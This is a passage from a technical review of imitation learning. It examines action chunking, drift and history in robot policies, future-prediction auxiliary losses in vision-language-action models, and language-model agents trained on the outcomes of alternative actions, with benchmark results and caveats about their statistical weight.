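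They then tested directly whether drift caused the failures, using a method similar to DAgger. They ran each policy until it had failed 50 times, and a person marked the moment at which each failed rollout began to go wrong. The simulator returned to that moment and the scripted demonstrator completed the task. They added 40 of these corrections to the training data, trained the policy further and repeated the process twice. They did this separately for blocks of 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15 actions, and one person marked 1,500 failures in total.

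If long blocks help mainly by limiting drift, corrections should help short blocks most and make them the best choice. With corrections, the best block length did not noticeably change for the demonstrator with hidden habits and became slightly shorter for the memoryless one. The corrections mostly fixed missed insertions and trouble screwing in the leg, but robots trained on the hidden habits still lined up the leg repeatedly without picking it up or inserting it.

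Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 similarly favoured shorter blocks only slightly. With only 100 memoryless demonstrations, however, blocks of four actions were best, which suggests that drift matters when data are scarce. Zeng and colleagues also tried adding noise during demonstration. Some settings raised success, but they did not clearly favour short blocks, and the noise may have created other problems for the policy.

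The correction test is good evidence against drift as the main explanation on this task, but it has two weaknesses. The memoryless policies already did best with very short blocks, so they had little room to improve. In the other half of the test, the corrections came from the program with hidden habits, so they contained the same confusing pauses as the original data. Memoryless corrections for those policies would have separated the two explanations better.

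### More history instead of longer blocks

If missing history is the problem, giving the policy more past frames should make long blocks unnecessary. On the table-leg task with 200 human demonstrations, the best block length fell from 6 actions with two frames to 1 or 2 actions with 16 or 20 frames. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with hidden habits, the best policy with a long history succeeded in 93.2% of rollouts, and the best two-frame policy in 90.6%.

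Zeng and colleagues also ran two real-world tasks on a two-armed robot that took ten actions a second. In one task it had to shake exactly one pill out of a bottle, and in the other it had to slide a slip of paper into a tight plastic bag. The table gives the success rates as percentages.

| Frames seen | Pill, blocks of 2 | Pill, blocks of 8 | Paper, blocks of 2 | Paper, blocks of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
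| 2 | 50 | 75 | 60 | 80 |
| 8 | 90 | 60 | 85 | 55 |
| 12 | 75 | 60 | 75 | 65 |

With two frames, the longer blocks did better on both tasks, and with eight frames, the shorter blocks did better. The best eight-frame policy beat the best two-frame policy by 90% to 75% on one task and 85% to 80% on the other, but each figure comes from only 20 trials, so these differences could be chance. The reversal in which block length did better on both tasks is more convincing.

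### Evidence that drift still matters

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the number of decisions from that of the observation's age. Its delayed policies choose a new action at every step, but from an observation several steps old. They make as many decisions as an ordinary single-step policy, so they should do just as badly if the benefit comes from making fewer decisions.

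| Success rate (%) | One action at a time | Blocks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90, a set of simulated household tasks, a fixed delay did better than blocks. On Tool Hang, a fixed delay recovered only about half of the benefit of blocks, but varying the delay at random recovered most of it. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to combining predictions from observations of different ages, which works like averaging several networks. So making fewer decisions is evidently not essential, at least at the 15 to 20 actions a second in these tests, but at 50 to 60 a second, delayed policies could not match blocks.

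This doesn't rule out drift, because an older observation comes from a time when the robot had strayed less. In the worst case that Lazzati and colleagues analyse, a single-step policy's error can double at every step. For a task of $T$ steps, blocks or delays of $k$ steps reduce this growth from $2^T$ to at most about $(k+1)^{T/k}$. With $T=40$ and $k=8$, the factor falls from about a trillion to 59,000.

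Across the Libero tasks, they also found little relation between how much the demonstrators relied on history and how much blocks helped. This seems to conflict with the August study, possibly because Libero provides only 50 demonstrations per task, fewer than the number at which Zeng and colleagues also found an effect of drift.

Scarce data can't fully explain the failures, though. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, trained policies on an unlimited stream of simulated demonstrations with human-like habits. On two tasks, single-step policies failed almost completely, while policies that acted in blocks of 25 steps worked. When the demonstrator planned afresh at every step, so that its past plans no longer mattered, the gap narrowed but did not close. Missing history and drift probably both contribute, and missing history is probably the larger factor in the August study's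 tasks.

### Telling drift from other causes

These experiments suggest measurements developers could make before choosing a remedy. None of the studies tested all four cases, so the last column is a prediction based on how the losses work.

| Suspected cause | Evidence for it | Likely benefit of an auxiliary loss on the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | The policy disagrees with an expert much more in its own rollouts than on held-out demonstrations, and corrections help | Modest, because the loss adds no examples of recovery |
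| Poor visual features | Success rises sharply when exact object positions replace the images | Large, if the loss trains the network to recognise the relevant objects |
| Pauses and inconsistent habits | Held-out error peaks where people pause or change direction | Small, because the current image doesn't show what the person will do |
| Too little history | Extra past frames help most when blocks are short | Small with short history, but possibly larger once the policy has more frames |

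Lazzati and colleagues give an example of the third pattern. In recordings of a person opening a drawer, the person stops for several steps after reaching the handle. A single-step policy and a delayed policy had similar held-out errors except near this pause, around step 80, where the single-step policy had a much higher error. Across Libero-90, an observation about ten steps old predicted the person's action better than the current one did. If the demonstrators had reacted only to the current view, the newest observation should have been the best predictor.

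Problems with pauses and short history often overlap, since a policy that remembers when a pause began can learn when to end it. But if two people prefer different routes for no visible reason, the policy can't tell which route to take at the start, even with a complete history. In that case, more consistent demonstrations would help more than extra frames of history.

Drift and poor features are also hard to separate. Park and Levine gave policies the same information about object positions and the robot's joints, but changed the relative scale of the numbers. The policies had almost identical errors on the demonstrations, but their success rates differed widely. For one task, they then measured how much the policies' actions differed from a fresh plan by the scripted expert in each situation the robot reached. This error tracked success better than held-out error did. A developer who made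 only this comparison might blame drift and collect corrections, although rescaling the inputs would have helped too. An auxiliary loss that improves the features might help for the same reason.

Adding history is also risky because it makes copying past actions easier. In Park and Levine's tests, policies with more history predicted the demonstrations better but often performed worse, even with unlimited data. The long-history policies in the August study were also trained to predict the past action that went with each earlier frame, and this auxiliary loss may have reduced the risk. Zeng and colleagues report no version without this loss, so we can't tell how much of the benefit of longer history depended on it.

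## Robots trained to predict the future as well as the action

A demonstration records what happens after each action as well as the action itself. When a person closes a gripper on a cup and lifts it, the next second of camera frames shows the cup rising. Cloning uses those frames only as inputs for predicting later actions, while a future-prediction loss also trains the model to predict the frames themselves.

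Like the loss for naming the object in the gripper, a loss for predicting the future may improve the policy's features. To predict that a cup will rise, the network has to encode whether the fingers surround it, whereas it could often predict the next small arm movement from the arm's previous motion alone.

In 2026, several groups trained robot policies with this loss and then retrained the same policies without it. These comparisons isolate the loss's effect better than the Playroom experiments, which added two auxiliary losses at once.

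### A predictor that developers delete after training

Many current robot policies start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on many images and texts. Developers add a part that outputs actions and train the combined model on demonstrations to make a vision-language-action model, or VLA. The π0.5 policy that Cowling tested on his robot arm is a VLA.

*Future Prediction as Training-Only Video Supervision for Pretrained VLA Policies* (2026) adds a video predictor to π0.5 during training. The vision-language part turns the current images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions into features. The action part uses these features to choose a block of 32 actions. The new predictor uses the same features and the current image to predict a compressed form of the video that follows. A frozen network computes this compressed form from the recorded frames.

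As with the extra heads described earlier, both losses adjust the shared part, and the developers delete the predictor after training. This leaves a policy with the same structure and speed as an ordinary π0.5.

A test on a real two-armed robot covered four tasks, such as stacking three bowls and hanging a cup on a mug tree. Both policies learned from the same 400 demonstrations with the same amount of training. The ordinary policy succeeded in 34 of 80 rollouts (42.5%), and the one trained with the video loss succeeded in 49 (61.25%). This is the best real-robot evidence for the loss, but the margin of error on the 19-point gain is about 15 points either way. Eight of the 15 extra successes came from stacking bowls. The test compared only one trained policy of each kind, so we don't know how much the result would change with retraining.

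The simulated results are harder to interpret because most of the scores for ordinary π0.5 come from other publications. On RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated two-armed tasks, five versions of the predictor gave average success rates of 67.4% to 71.2%, against a published 58.3% for π0.5. A predictor with 2.2 billion parameters did better than one with 5 billion when both started from random values. Starting from a trained video generator helped the larger predictor but hurt the smaller one. The loss can evidently help without a good video model.

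According to the paper's text, the smallest predictor lowered success in randomised scenes, but the tables show a rise from 46.0% to 53.8%.

### V-JEPA Policy, step by step

*V-JEPA Policy* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative ablation. Its policy contains no vision-language model. It combines a frozen image encoder and a frozen text encoder with two networks trained from scratch on the demonstrations, and it keeps using its predictor.

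The image encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, learned from videos with some regions hidden by predicting features of those regions from the visible ones, rather than reproducing their pixels. Its features should therefore retain the predictable parts of a scene, such as where a moving arm is heading, more than details such as the grain of a table top.

The policy works as follows:

1. The encoder turns two recent frames from each camera into a grid of features, called the context.
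2. During training, the same encoder also processes later frames of the demonstration. Its features for these frames are the prediction targets.
3. The predictor, with about 0.5 billion parameters, receives the context, the instruction, the robot's joint positions and a set of blank placeholders, one for each position in the future grid. Information flows both ways between the context and the placeholders. After 24 layers, the network outputs its predicted features at the placeholders.
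4. The action part, with about 0.1 billion parameters, starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into a block of actions. At every layer, it reads the predictor's internal features at the context positions. It doesn't read the finished prediction.

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L=L_{\text{action}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{future}},\qquad L_{\text{future}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|P(Z^{c},m,\ell,q)-Z^{+}\big\|_1$$

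$P$ is the predictor, $Z^c$ the context, $m$ the placeholders, $\ell$ the instruction, $q$ the joint positions and $Z^+$ the target features. The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences. If two target features were 0.2 and 0.9 and the predictor output 0.1 and 0.5, these two would add 0.5 to the loss. $L_{\text{action}}$ is the same kind of noise-refining loss that NitroGen uses, and the weight $\lambda$ is 1.

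This simple version works only if the encoder stays frozen. If the future loss could also change the encoder, training could bring the loss to zero by making the encoder output the same features for every image.

The action part takes the predictor's internal features as input, so the action loss also adjusts the predictor, and developers can't delete it after training. The predictor runs once for each block of actions, without generating an image of the future.

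### Two benchmarks and one ablation

LIBERO is a benchmark of 40 simulated robot-arm tasks, from the same collection as the Libero-90 tasks in the work on action blocks. It has four groups of ten tasks. Three vary the spatial arrangement, the objects or the goal, and the fourth has longer tasks with several stages. Zhang and colleagues trained on 1,693 demonstrations and ran each task 50 times, for 2,000 rollouts.

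LIBERO-Plus tests how well a policy performs when these tasks are changed. Its 10,030 altered versions change the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the amount of image noise or the layout of the objects. The experiments below use policies trained only on the standard tasks.

The ablation removed the future loss alone, and then the placeholders as well.

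| Version of V-JEPA Policy | LIBERO (%) | LIBERO-Plus (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No placeholders, no future loss | 92.55 | 65.86 |
| Placeholders, no future loss | 91.65 | 68.81 |
| Placeholders and future loss | 97.25 | 79.25 |

The last two versions have the same architecture, data, random seed and number of updates. Turning on the future loss raised success by 5.6 points on LIBERO and 10.4 on LIBERO-Plus. Without the loss, the placeholders made little difference, so the gain doesn't come from extra computation.

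The evaluation used too many rollouts for luck to explain the gains, but luck in training might explain part of them, since Zhang and colleagues trained each version with only one seed. The loss may also speed up learning rather than improve the policy's final performance. All three versions trained for ten passes through the demonstrations. Training the complete policy almost three times as long raised its LIBERO-Plus score only from 79.25% to 81.64%, but there is no equally long run for the version without the loss.

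### Removing the loss from a VLA

*PLaW-VLA* (2026) tests a similar loss in a policy that starts from π0.5. Its predictor also works with V-JEPA features, and outputs one prediction for the near future and one for slightly later. The action part takes both predictions directly as input. The predictor first learns from videos without action labels. The whole policy then learns from robot recordings, and finally learns the target tasks.

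Removing the prediction loss lowered success from 97.40% to 96.30% on LIBERO and from 72.70% to 67.56% on LIBERO-Plus. The developers removed it only in the last of three training stages, after the policy had already learned to predict the future, so the ablation may understate what the loss contributes over all of training. But the action part still used the predictor's outputs, even though training no longer kept them accurate, which could have made the drop larger.

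Another comparison avoids this second problem by testing a policy with and without the predictor. Both versions were trained on the same robot data, without the first training stage. The predictor added only 0.2 points on LIBERO and 3.6 on LIBERO-Plus.

The results are averages over three evaluation seeds, which vary the test rollouts but not the training. Saved versions of the complete policy give some idea of the remaining uncertainty. Between 30,000 and 50,000 updates, its LIBERO score ranged from 96.47% to 97.40%, the highest of which is the published figure. The 1.1-point drop on LIBERO is only slightly larger than that range. The 5.1-point drop on LIBERO-Plus is more convincing, because the complete policy's score there fell by 2.1 points between 30,000 and 50,000 updates.

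On LIBERO-Plus, the complete policy's lead over a policy trained without the first two stages shrank from 11.9 points at 30,000 updates to 2.8 points at 50,000.

*SmolWAM* (Owolabi, Olawore et al., 2026) reports a larger effect on LIBERO, but its cause is harder to identify. The paper describes compressing a large policy that predicts both video and actions into a small one, which learned from demonstrations and the large policy's outputs. The small policy succeeded in 95.5% of 400 rollouts, compared with 89.3% for a version trained only on actions.

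The complete policy learned to predict future images, the robot's future joint positions and the value of the situation, and to match the large policy's own predictions of the future. The action-only version learned none of these, and any of them could account for the 6.2-point difference, as Owolabi and colleagues acknowledge. They also trained each version with only one seed. When they trained the complete policy for another 7,500 steps, its score in one group of tasks fell from 99% to 94%.

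The action-only version also had a slightly higher action error on held-out demonstrations (0.096 compared with 0.091). At least part of the benefit may therefore come from greater accuracy in familiar situations rather than better recovery from mistakes.

### Is the gain larger when conditions change?

In V-JEPA Policy and PLaW-VLA, the future-prediction loss added more points on LIBERO-Plus than on LIBERO. Policies already succeed at nearly everything on standard LIBERO, which leaves little room for improvement, so the larger gain on LIBERO-Plus may not mean that predicting the future mainly helps a policy to generalise. Comparing the share of failures that the loss removed on each benchmark would help to account for this difference in room for improvement.

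Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) provide two more comparisons using VLAFlow, a framework for training VLAs with different losses but the same architecture, data and action format. They trained policies on the target tasks with and without pretraining on about 5,000 hours of robot recordings. Their future-predicting policies also received V-JEPA features of the current image as input, so the VLAFlow rows below don't isolate the effect of the loss. The π0.5 row isn't fully matched either, because its LIBERO score without the loss comes from another publication.

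| Policy | LIBERO, without and with future prediction (%) | LIBERO-Plus, without and with (%) | Failures removed, LIBERO | Failures removed, LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA Policy | 91.65, 97.25 | 68.81, 79.25 | 67% | 33% |
| PLaW-VLA | 96.30, 97.40 | 67.56, 72.70 | 30% | 16% |
| π0.5 with deleted predictor | 96.85, 98.05 | 84.66, 85.15 | 38% | 3% |
| VLAFlow, no robot pretraining | 97.0, 97.4 | 59.9, 66.1 | 13% | 15% |
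| VLAFlow, robot pretraining | 97.5, 98.5 | 68.8, 72.6 | 40% | 12% |

The gain in points was larger on LIBERO-Plus than on standard LIBERO in four of the five comparisons. The exception was π0.5, which gained 1.2 points on LIBERO and 0.5 on LIBERO-Plus. As a share of failures, however, the gain was larger on standard LIBERO in four of the five, so the evidence doesn't support a general rule that the loss matters most under changed conditions.

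The effect of future prediction also depends on how test conditions differ from training. In VLAFlow, it helped most when the robot started from an unfamiliar position, raising success from 32.0% to 48.7% without robot pretraining and from 57.8% to 73.8% with it. With pretraining, however, it lowered success by about 5 points under new camera viewpoints and by 3 under image noise. *PLaW-VLA* reports its lowest scores under the same two changes and suggests that they disrupt the images from which the policy has to predict.

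Xia and colleagues found an even sharper contrast in SimplerEnv, which simulates a WidowX arm and a Google robot. Without robot pretraining, the future-predicting policy did worse than the action-only policy on a Google robot test that changes how the scenes look (51.6% vs. 60.4%). With pretraining, it did much better than the action-only policy (71.1% vs. 55.5%).

### Would any extra task do?

A second objective might help only because it keeps a network from fitting the recorded actions too closely. If so, what the network had to predict wouldn't matter much.

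Xia and colleagues tested this idea on a different auxiliary loss, which trains the vision-language part to describe each block of actions in words, for example by naming the direction the arm moves. In one version, they shuffled the descriptions within each training batch, so that most blocks were paired with another block's description. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Test | No descriptions | Correct descriptions | Shuffled descriptions |
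|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 97.5 | 97.2 | 97.0 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 68.8 | 72.3 | 65.8 |
| WidowX arm | 65.9 | 65.6 | 47.1 |
| Google robot, usual appearance | 68.2 | 74.6 | 73.2 |
| Google robot, altered appearance | 55.5 | 59.2 | 33.3 |

Shuffling the descriptions made little difference on standard LIBERO, but it greatly reduced success in three of the other four tests. The exception was the Google robot with its usual appearance, where shuffled descriptions kept most of the gain. The content of an auxiliary loss therefore clearly matters. However, policies with shuffled descriptions often did worse than policies with none, so the wrong descriptions were harmful. This means the test can't show how much of the benefit of correct descriptions comes simply from having a second task.

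Developers could run the same experiment for future prediction by training a policy to predict the future of some other episode and checking whether the benefit disappears. Xia and colleagues report no such test, but they did separate the effect of the future loss from that of the extra input. On the WidowX arm, a policy pretrained on actions alone succeeded in 65.9% of rollouts. Adding V-JEPA features of the current image gave 62.0%, and also adding the future loss during pretraining gave 74.2%. So access to good features wasn't enough, and the gain came from training the policy to predict how they would change.

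These scores come from the best saved version of each policy, so they are all somewhat optimistic, but the 12-point gain is still large. The future loss also helped when the policies learned both robots' tasks together, adding 14 points.

The choice of features matters too, although it is less clear why. V-JEPA Policy scored 79.25% on LIBERO-Plus, but 67.0% with features from DINOv2, an encoder trained on still images, and 46.4% with features from a network trained to compress and reconstruct video. Changing the encoder changed both the policy's input and its prediction target. PLaW-VLA lost only 1.8 points when its developers replaced V-JEPA with another reconstruction network, so poor targets probably don't explain all of V-JEPA Policy's drop to 46.4%.

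### When the extra prediction doesn't help

A future loss can take too much of a network's capacity. In VLAFlow, a policy trained on both robots' tasks without robot pretraining succeeded in 69.0% of WidowX rollouts with no future loss. Adding a future loss with a tenth of the action loss's weight raised success to 73.4%, but giving the two losses equal weight reduced it to 64.3%.

Predicting 32 frames ahead instead of 8 was worse still, with success falling to 59.9%. This is probably because the distant future depends less on what the robot should do now. A frame from just after a grasp shows where the fingers have to go, but one from much later may show an arm that has put the cup down and moved away.

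The best weight is uncertain, though. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained policy for the WidowX arm with four weights on the future loss. Success was 74.2% with a weight of 0, 66.4% with 0.01, 74.5% with 0.1 and 70.6% with 1. Because success was higher at both 0 and 0.1, the drop at 0.01 is more likely due to chance differences between training runs than to the weight itself. Those differences would have to amount to several percentage points.

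In *FutureVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that predicting the future can help or hurt, depending on the form of the target. They first trained a network on short video clips and the accompanying actions. They then trained a VLA, which saw only the current image, to produce features similar to the network's features for the clip that followed. On the WidowX arm, a simple version of this lowered success from 62.5% to 58.4%. They attribute the drop to the clip features mixing movement with irrelevant scene details. Success rose to 65.6% when they trained separate features for the scene and the movement, and to 71.9% when the movement features could also draw on the scene features.

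These differences are less certain than they look. The single-task success rates are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests 24 rollouts for each of the four tasks. If so, the drop to 58.4% is a difference of four rollouts out of 96. The full method added 9.4 points in each of two types of VLA, and those two results together are more persuasive than either alone.

Similar caution applies to the comparison of optical flow and masks in *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Optical flow describes how each part of an image moves from one frame to the next. A mask, generated here by another network, marks which pixels belong to the hand or the robot's gripper. Li and colleagues used both as targets for a network that compresses the change between two frames into a short code. Their policy then learns to predict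 these codes together with its actions, so the extra losses affect the policy only through the codes.

| Extra target for the code network | Success with 10% of demonstrations (%) | Success with all demonstrations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 79.3 |
| Optical flow | 63.5 | 78.6 |
| Masks | 65.6 | 80.8 |

Masks may work better because they focus the codes on where the robot touches things, whereas flow covers everything that moves. But each figure comes from about 1,200 rollouts on 24 simulated tasks, and chance alone could produce differences of three points. The differences are in the same direction for both amounts of data, but they don't establish that flow hurts or that masks help.

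### Keeping the predictor or deleting it

Removing the predictor after training saves time, but a policy may do better if it can use the prediction. Li and colleagues compared two policies that both learned to predict future video. One also predicted video while acting and took 593 milliseconds to produce each block of actions, while the other skipped the prediction and took 197. On LIBERO-Plus, the slower policy succeeded in 70.4% of rollouts and the faster one in 60.0%. On the 24 tasks above, the slower policy led by 8.1 points when trained on a tenth of the demonstrations, but by only 2.5 when trained on all of them.

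This doesn't contradict the gains of π0.5 with a deleted predictor, since that study compared it with a policy that had never learned to predict video. The PLaW-VLA study makes both comparisons in one system. When the developers kept the loss but retrained the action part without access to the predictions, success on LIBERO-Plus was 69.8%, which is 2.9 points below the complete policy and 2.3 points above the policy without the loss. The loss seems to help partly by shaping shared features and partly by producing predictions that the action part can use as input.

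Developers have to decide before training whether they will later remove the predictor. Hiding the predictions from a finished PLaW-VLA policy lowered its success rate on LIBERO from 97.40% to 93.05%. A policy retrained without the predictions reached 96.85%, because it had never learned to rely on them.

### Learning from video without actions

A loss for predicting the future doesn't require a record of the robot's actions, so it can also use videos that are useless for cloning. Zhang and colleagues pretrained the predictor of V-JEPA Policy on DROID, a large collection of robot recordings from homes and offices, without using the recorded actions. They then trained the policy on the LIBERO demonstrations as before. The success rate rose from 97.25% to 98.70% on LIBERO and from 79.25% to 91.50% on LIBERO-Plus.

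The largest gain by far was on reworded instructions, where success rose from 64.9% to 94.6%. DROID includes many different written instructions, so some of this gain probably comes from better language processing rather than better predictions of movement.

Pretraining also helped a real two-armed robot, which cleared a table in 15 of 20 rollouts instead of 11 and put a saucer in a rack in 17 of 20 instead of 7. Zhang and colleagues did not test the real robot without the future loss, so these results show the value of additional video but not of the loss by itself.

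In VLAFlow, a policy pretrained only to predict the future, with no action loss, did worse than the same policy without any robot pretraining. It succeeded in 65.1% of WidowX rollouts, compared with 71.9%. One possible reason is that this pretraining changed the whole vision-language model, while Zhang and colleagues kept their image and text encoders frozen.

### The future that the expert caused

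All of these losses take their targets from recordings in which an expert, or at least a competent demonstrator, was in control. The predictors in V-JEPA Policy and VLAFlow also are not given the robot's next action, so they learn what usually happens when a competent person continues from the current state, not what would happen if the robot did something else.

After a missed grasp, the predictor may output features of a rising cup. If the action part reads this prediction, the robot may be more likely to lift an empty gripper. *PLaW-VLA* describes this risk as a limitation of its own method, because predictions get worse when the robot leaves the expected path, and bad predictions can then affect its next actions.

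Xia and colleagues recorded 80 rollouts of a future-predicting policy on the WidowX arm and compared its predictions with the camera images from eight steps later. The average prediction error was 0.23 in the 61 successful rollouts and 0.29 in the 19 failures. The errors were similar at first but diverged after about 30 steps. Bad predictions may have caused the failures, or the policy may have already drifted into unfamiliar situations that were harder to predict.

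Results from a second policy suggest that drift is the explanation. This policy had the same pretraining but no future loss during fine-tuning, and its predictions were much worse, with an error of about 0.35 in both successes and failures. Yet it also succeeded in 61 of 80 rollouts. It evidently didn't need accurate predictions during the task to succeed, even though learning to predict during pretraining had helped.

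The loss could still improve recovery by leading the policy to represent unfamiliar situations more like familiar ones. The large gains in VLAFlow when the arm starts in positions that the demonstrations don't cover fit this idea. But starting in an unusual position is different from having made a mistake, such as knocking something over or closing the gripper without grasping anything. None of these studies put a robot in a situation like that and compared how often it recovered with and without the loss.

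## Language-model agents trained on the consequences of their own actions

The future-prediction losses for robots used only what happened after a demonstrator's action. Trying other actions is slow and sometimes risky on a real robot, but it is easy on a simulated website, where a program can return to the same page and click something else. Researchers have therefore begun to train language-model agents on the results of actions that the expert did not take.

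Developers often start training such an agent with supervised fine-tuning. They collect recordings of an expert using a website or a set of software tools, then train a language model to produce the expert's next action. This is behavioural cloning. The observation is text, such as the contents of a web page, and so is the action, such as "click[buy now]". A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the log-probability of an action is a sum over its tokens:

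$$\ln \pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\sum_k \ln p_\theta(w_k\mid s,\,w_{<k})$$

Here $s$ is everything the agent has observed, $w_k$ is the $k$-th token of the action $a$, and $w_{<k}$ are the tokens before it. If an action has three tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the action has a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.32.

The agent also has a weakness common in imitation learning. If it opens the wrong product page, the recordings may not cover the situation it is in, and its training included no examples of what a wrong click leads to.

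### Trying what the expert didn't do

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, add such examples without rewards. For every situation $s_i$ in the recordings, they sample $K$ alternatives to the expert's action $a_i$ from the model they are about to train. They then carry out each alternative $a_i^j$ and record the resulting state $s_i^j$.

One of their examples comes from WebShop, a simulated online shop. A customer wants blue wireless Bluetooth headphones for less than $130. The agent has opened the page of a children's model that costs $24.99 and comes in ten colours, including "blue with ears" and "non-ears blue". The expert clicks "non-ears blue". The agent could instead click "Prev", which leads back to the search results, or "Buy Now", which leads to a page thanking the customer for the purchase even though the agent hasn't chosen a colour.

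The first way to use these records is next-state prediction, which Zhang and colleagues call implicit world modelling. The model receives a situation and an action, and learns to write what comes next:

$$L_{\text{IWM}}(\theta)=-\sum_{i,j}\ln p_\theta\big(s_i^j\mid s_i,a_i^j\big)$$

In the example, the model learns to write a short description of the search results that appear after a click on "Prev" and of the thank-you page that appears after "Buy Now". The training data also include the result of the expert's click. After this stage, the same network trains on the expert's actions with the ordinary cloning loss. By then it might have learned that "Buy Now" ends the shopping, which should help it decide when to click it.

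The second way is self-reflection. A language model receives the expert's action, the alternatives and all their outcomes, and writes an explanation $c_i^j$ of why the expert's action was better. The agent then learns to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action:

$$L_{\text{SR}}(\theta)=-\sum_{i,j}\Big[\ln p_\theta\big(c_i^j\mid s_i\big)+\ln p_\theta\big(a_i\mid s_i,c_i^j\big)\Big]$$

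The second term is the cloning loss with the explanation as an extra input. For the headphones, the explanation is that "non-ears blue" meets the colour requirement, while going back to the search results makes no progress. It also includes the claim that the blue version with ears "may not be the desired style", but the customer never mentioned ears, so either blue would do. The model had access to the expert's action and generated a reason for it.

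Another example shows a more serious problem. A customer-service agent has to look up a customer by name and postcode. One reason given in the written explanation for choosing a particular lookup tool is that the tool has already returned the customer's ID. But in use, the agent has to write its explanation before it calls the tool, so training on such text could teach it to state results it doesn't have. The writer of the explanation had information the agent lacks, like the expert who knew which box held the prize.

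### Results in eight environments

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion. The eight environments include household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld), travel planning, tool use and web browsing. The "experts" were people in WebShop, a language model in the customer-service test, and the best agents from a public leaderboard in the web-browsing test.

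The table gives success rates in per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model. For SearchQA, in which the agent answers questions using a search engine, it instead gives the overlap between the agent's answers and the correct ones.

| Environment | Cloning | Next-state prediction, then cloning | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
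| TravelPlanner | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (software tools) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (web browsing) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods beat cloning in all eight environments with all three models. For the 8-billion-parameter model, next-state prediction added 5.3 points on average and self-reflection added 7.3. Self-reflection helped most in ScienceWorld and travel planning, where the agent has to keep track of several constraints or steps.

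Most individual gains are less certain than the overall pattern. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks, so the rise from 4.9% to 8.5% means 14 completed tasks instead of 8. Next-state prediction also improved the results of two much larger models on this test, from 13.3% to 16.4% for one with 70 billion parameters and from 12.7% to 17.6% for one with 72 billion.

On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, next-state prediction raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from 63.3% to 78.1%, a gain nearly three times as large as on familiar tasks. This 15-point gain probably overstates the typical benefit, because the cloned 8-billion-parameter model was unusually weak on unfamiliar tasks. The cloned 3-billion-parameter model succeeded in 74.2% of them, and next-state prediction raised that only to 77.3%.

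The extra data can also replace some of the expert demonstrations. On WebShop, either method with one eighth of the demonstrations (about 200 of 1,571) beat cloning with all of them. On ALFWorld, half were enough. This saves a lot of work if demonstrations are hard to collect and actions are easy to try out.

Zhang and colleagues chose the number of training updates that suited cloning, then gave their own methods the same number. This should rule out longer training as the explanation, but the match is hard to verify for WebShop. One pass through its 122,954 next-state examples takes about as many updates as eight passes through the 15,464 expert actions. The number of updates can match only if the cloned model made more than eight passes, and the description of the WebShop training doesn't include how many it made.

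### Which part of the new data helps

The two methods add several things at once, including more training text, examples of reasoning, a comparison between good and bad actions, and real outcomes. Zhang and colleagues ran further comparisons with the 8-billion-parameter model to separate the effects of some of these.

Adding reasoning that wasn't based on the outcomes of actions lowered success rates. In one comparison, the model wrote a reason for each expert action without trying any alternatives, and training kept only the reasons that led the model to the expert's action. Success fell from 47.3% to 25.0% on WebShop and from 80.5% to 74.2% on ALFWorld. Many of the reasons mentioned tools or facts that didn't exist. However, the model's choice rarely matched the expert's, so this version also had much less training data. Simply making the cloned model reason for longer before each action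 lowered success even more, to zero on WebShop.

*Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations written with and without knowledge of outcomes more fairly, using a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. After light cloning on 32 recordings, the model succeeded in 12.0% of ALFWorld tasks. Training it first on reasoning written without outcomes raised this to 14.8%, and training it first on lessons written with knowledge of the outcomes raised it to 20.8%. On WebShop the figures were 4.2%, 5.2% and 6.2%, which are too close to tell apart. Knowing the outcomes therefore seems to improve explanations, but explanations written without them needn't be harmful.

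The most important comparison that Zhang and colleagues do not report is with a model that learns next-state prediction from the expert's actions alone, as the robots in the previous section did. If this worked just as well, the agent's own actions would be unnecessary. They do show that next-state prediction improves as $K$ grows, but a larger $K$ also means more training examples.

SearchQA may be an exception. Their appendix describes its next-state data as coming "from expert trajectories", in the same quantity as the cloning data. If this refers only to the expert's own searches, the SearchQA gains of 0.9 to 3.3 points came without any alternative actions. But it could equally refer to alternatives that the model tried along the expert's path.

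Cai and colleagues ran a test closer to the missing control, using four environments. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model to predict what followed each recorded action in 8,844 expert runs, without trying alternative actions, and then trained it to imitate the actions in those runs. Overall success was 59.6%, compared with 61.1% for imitation alone. Adding prediction raised success on ScienceWorld from 70.2% to 79.8% but lowered it on WebShop from 94.5% to 83.0%. Predicting summaries instead of complete observations restored the WebShop score but lowered success on ALFWorld from 33.3% to 20.0%.

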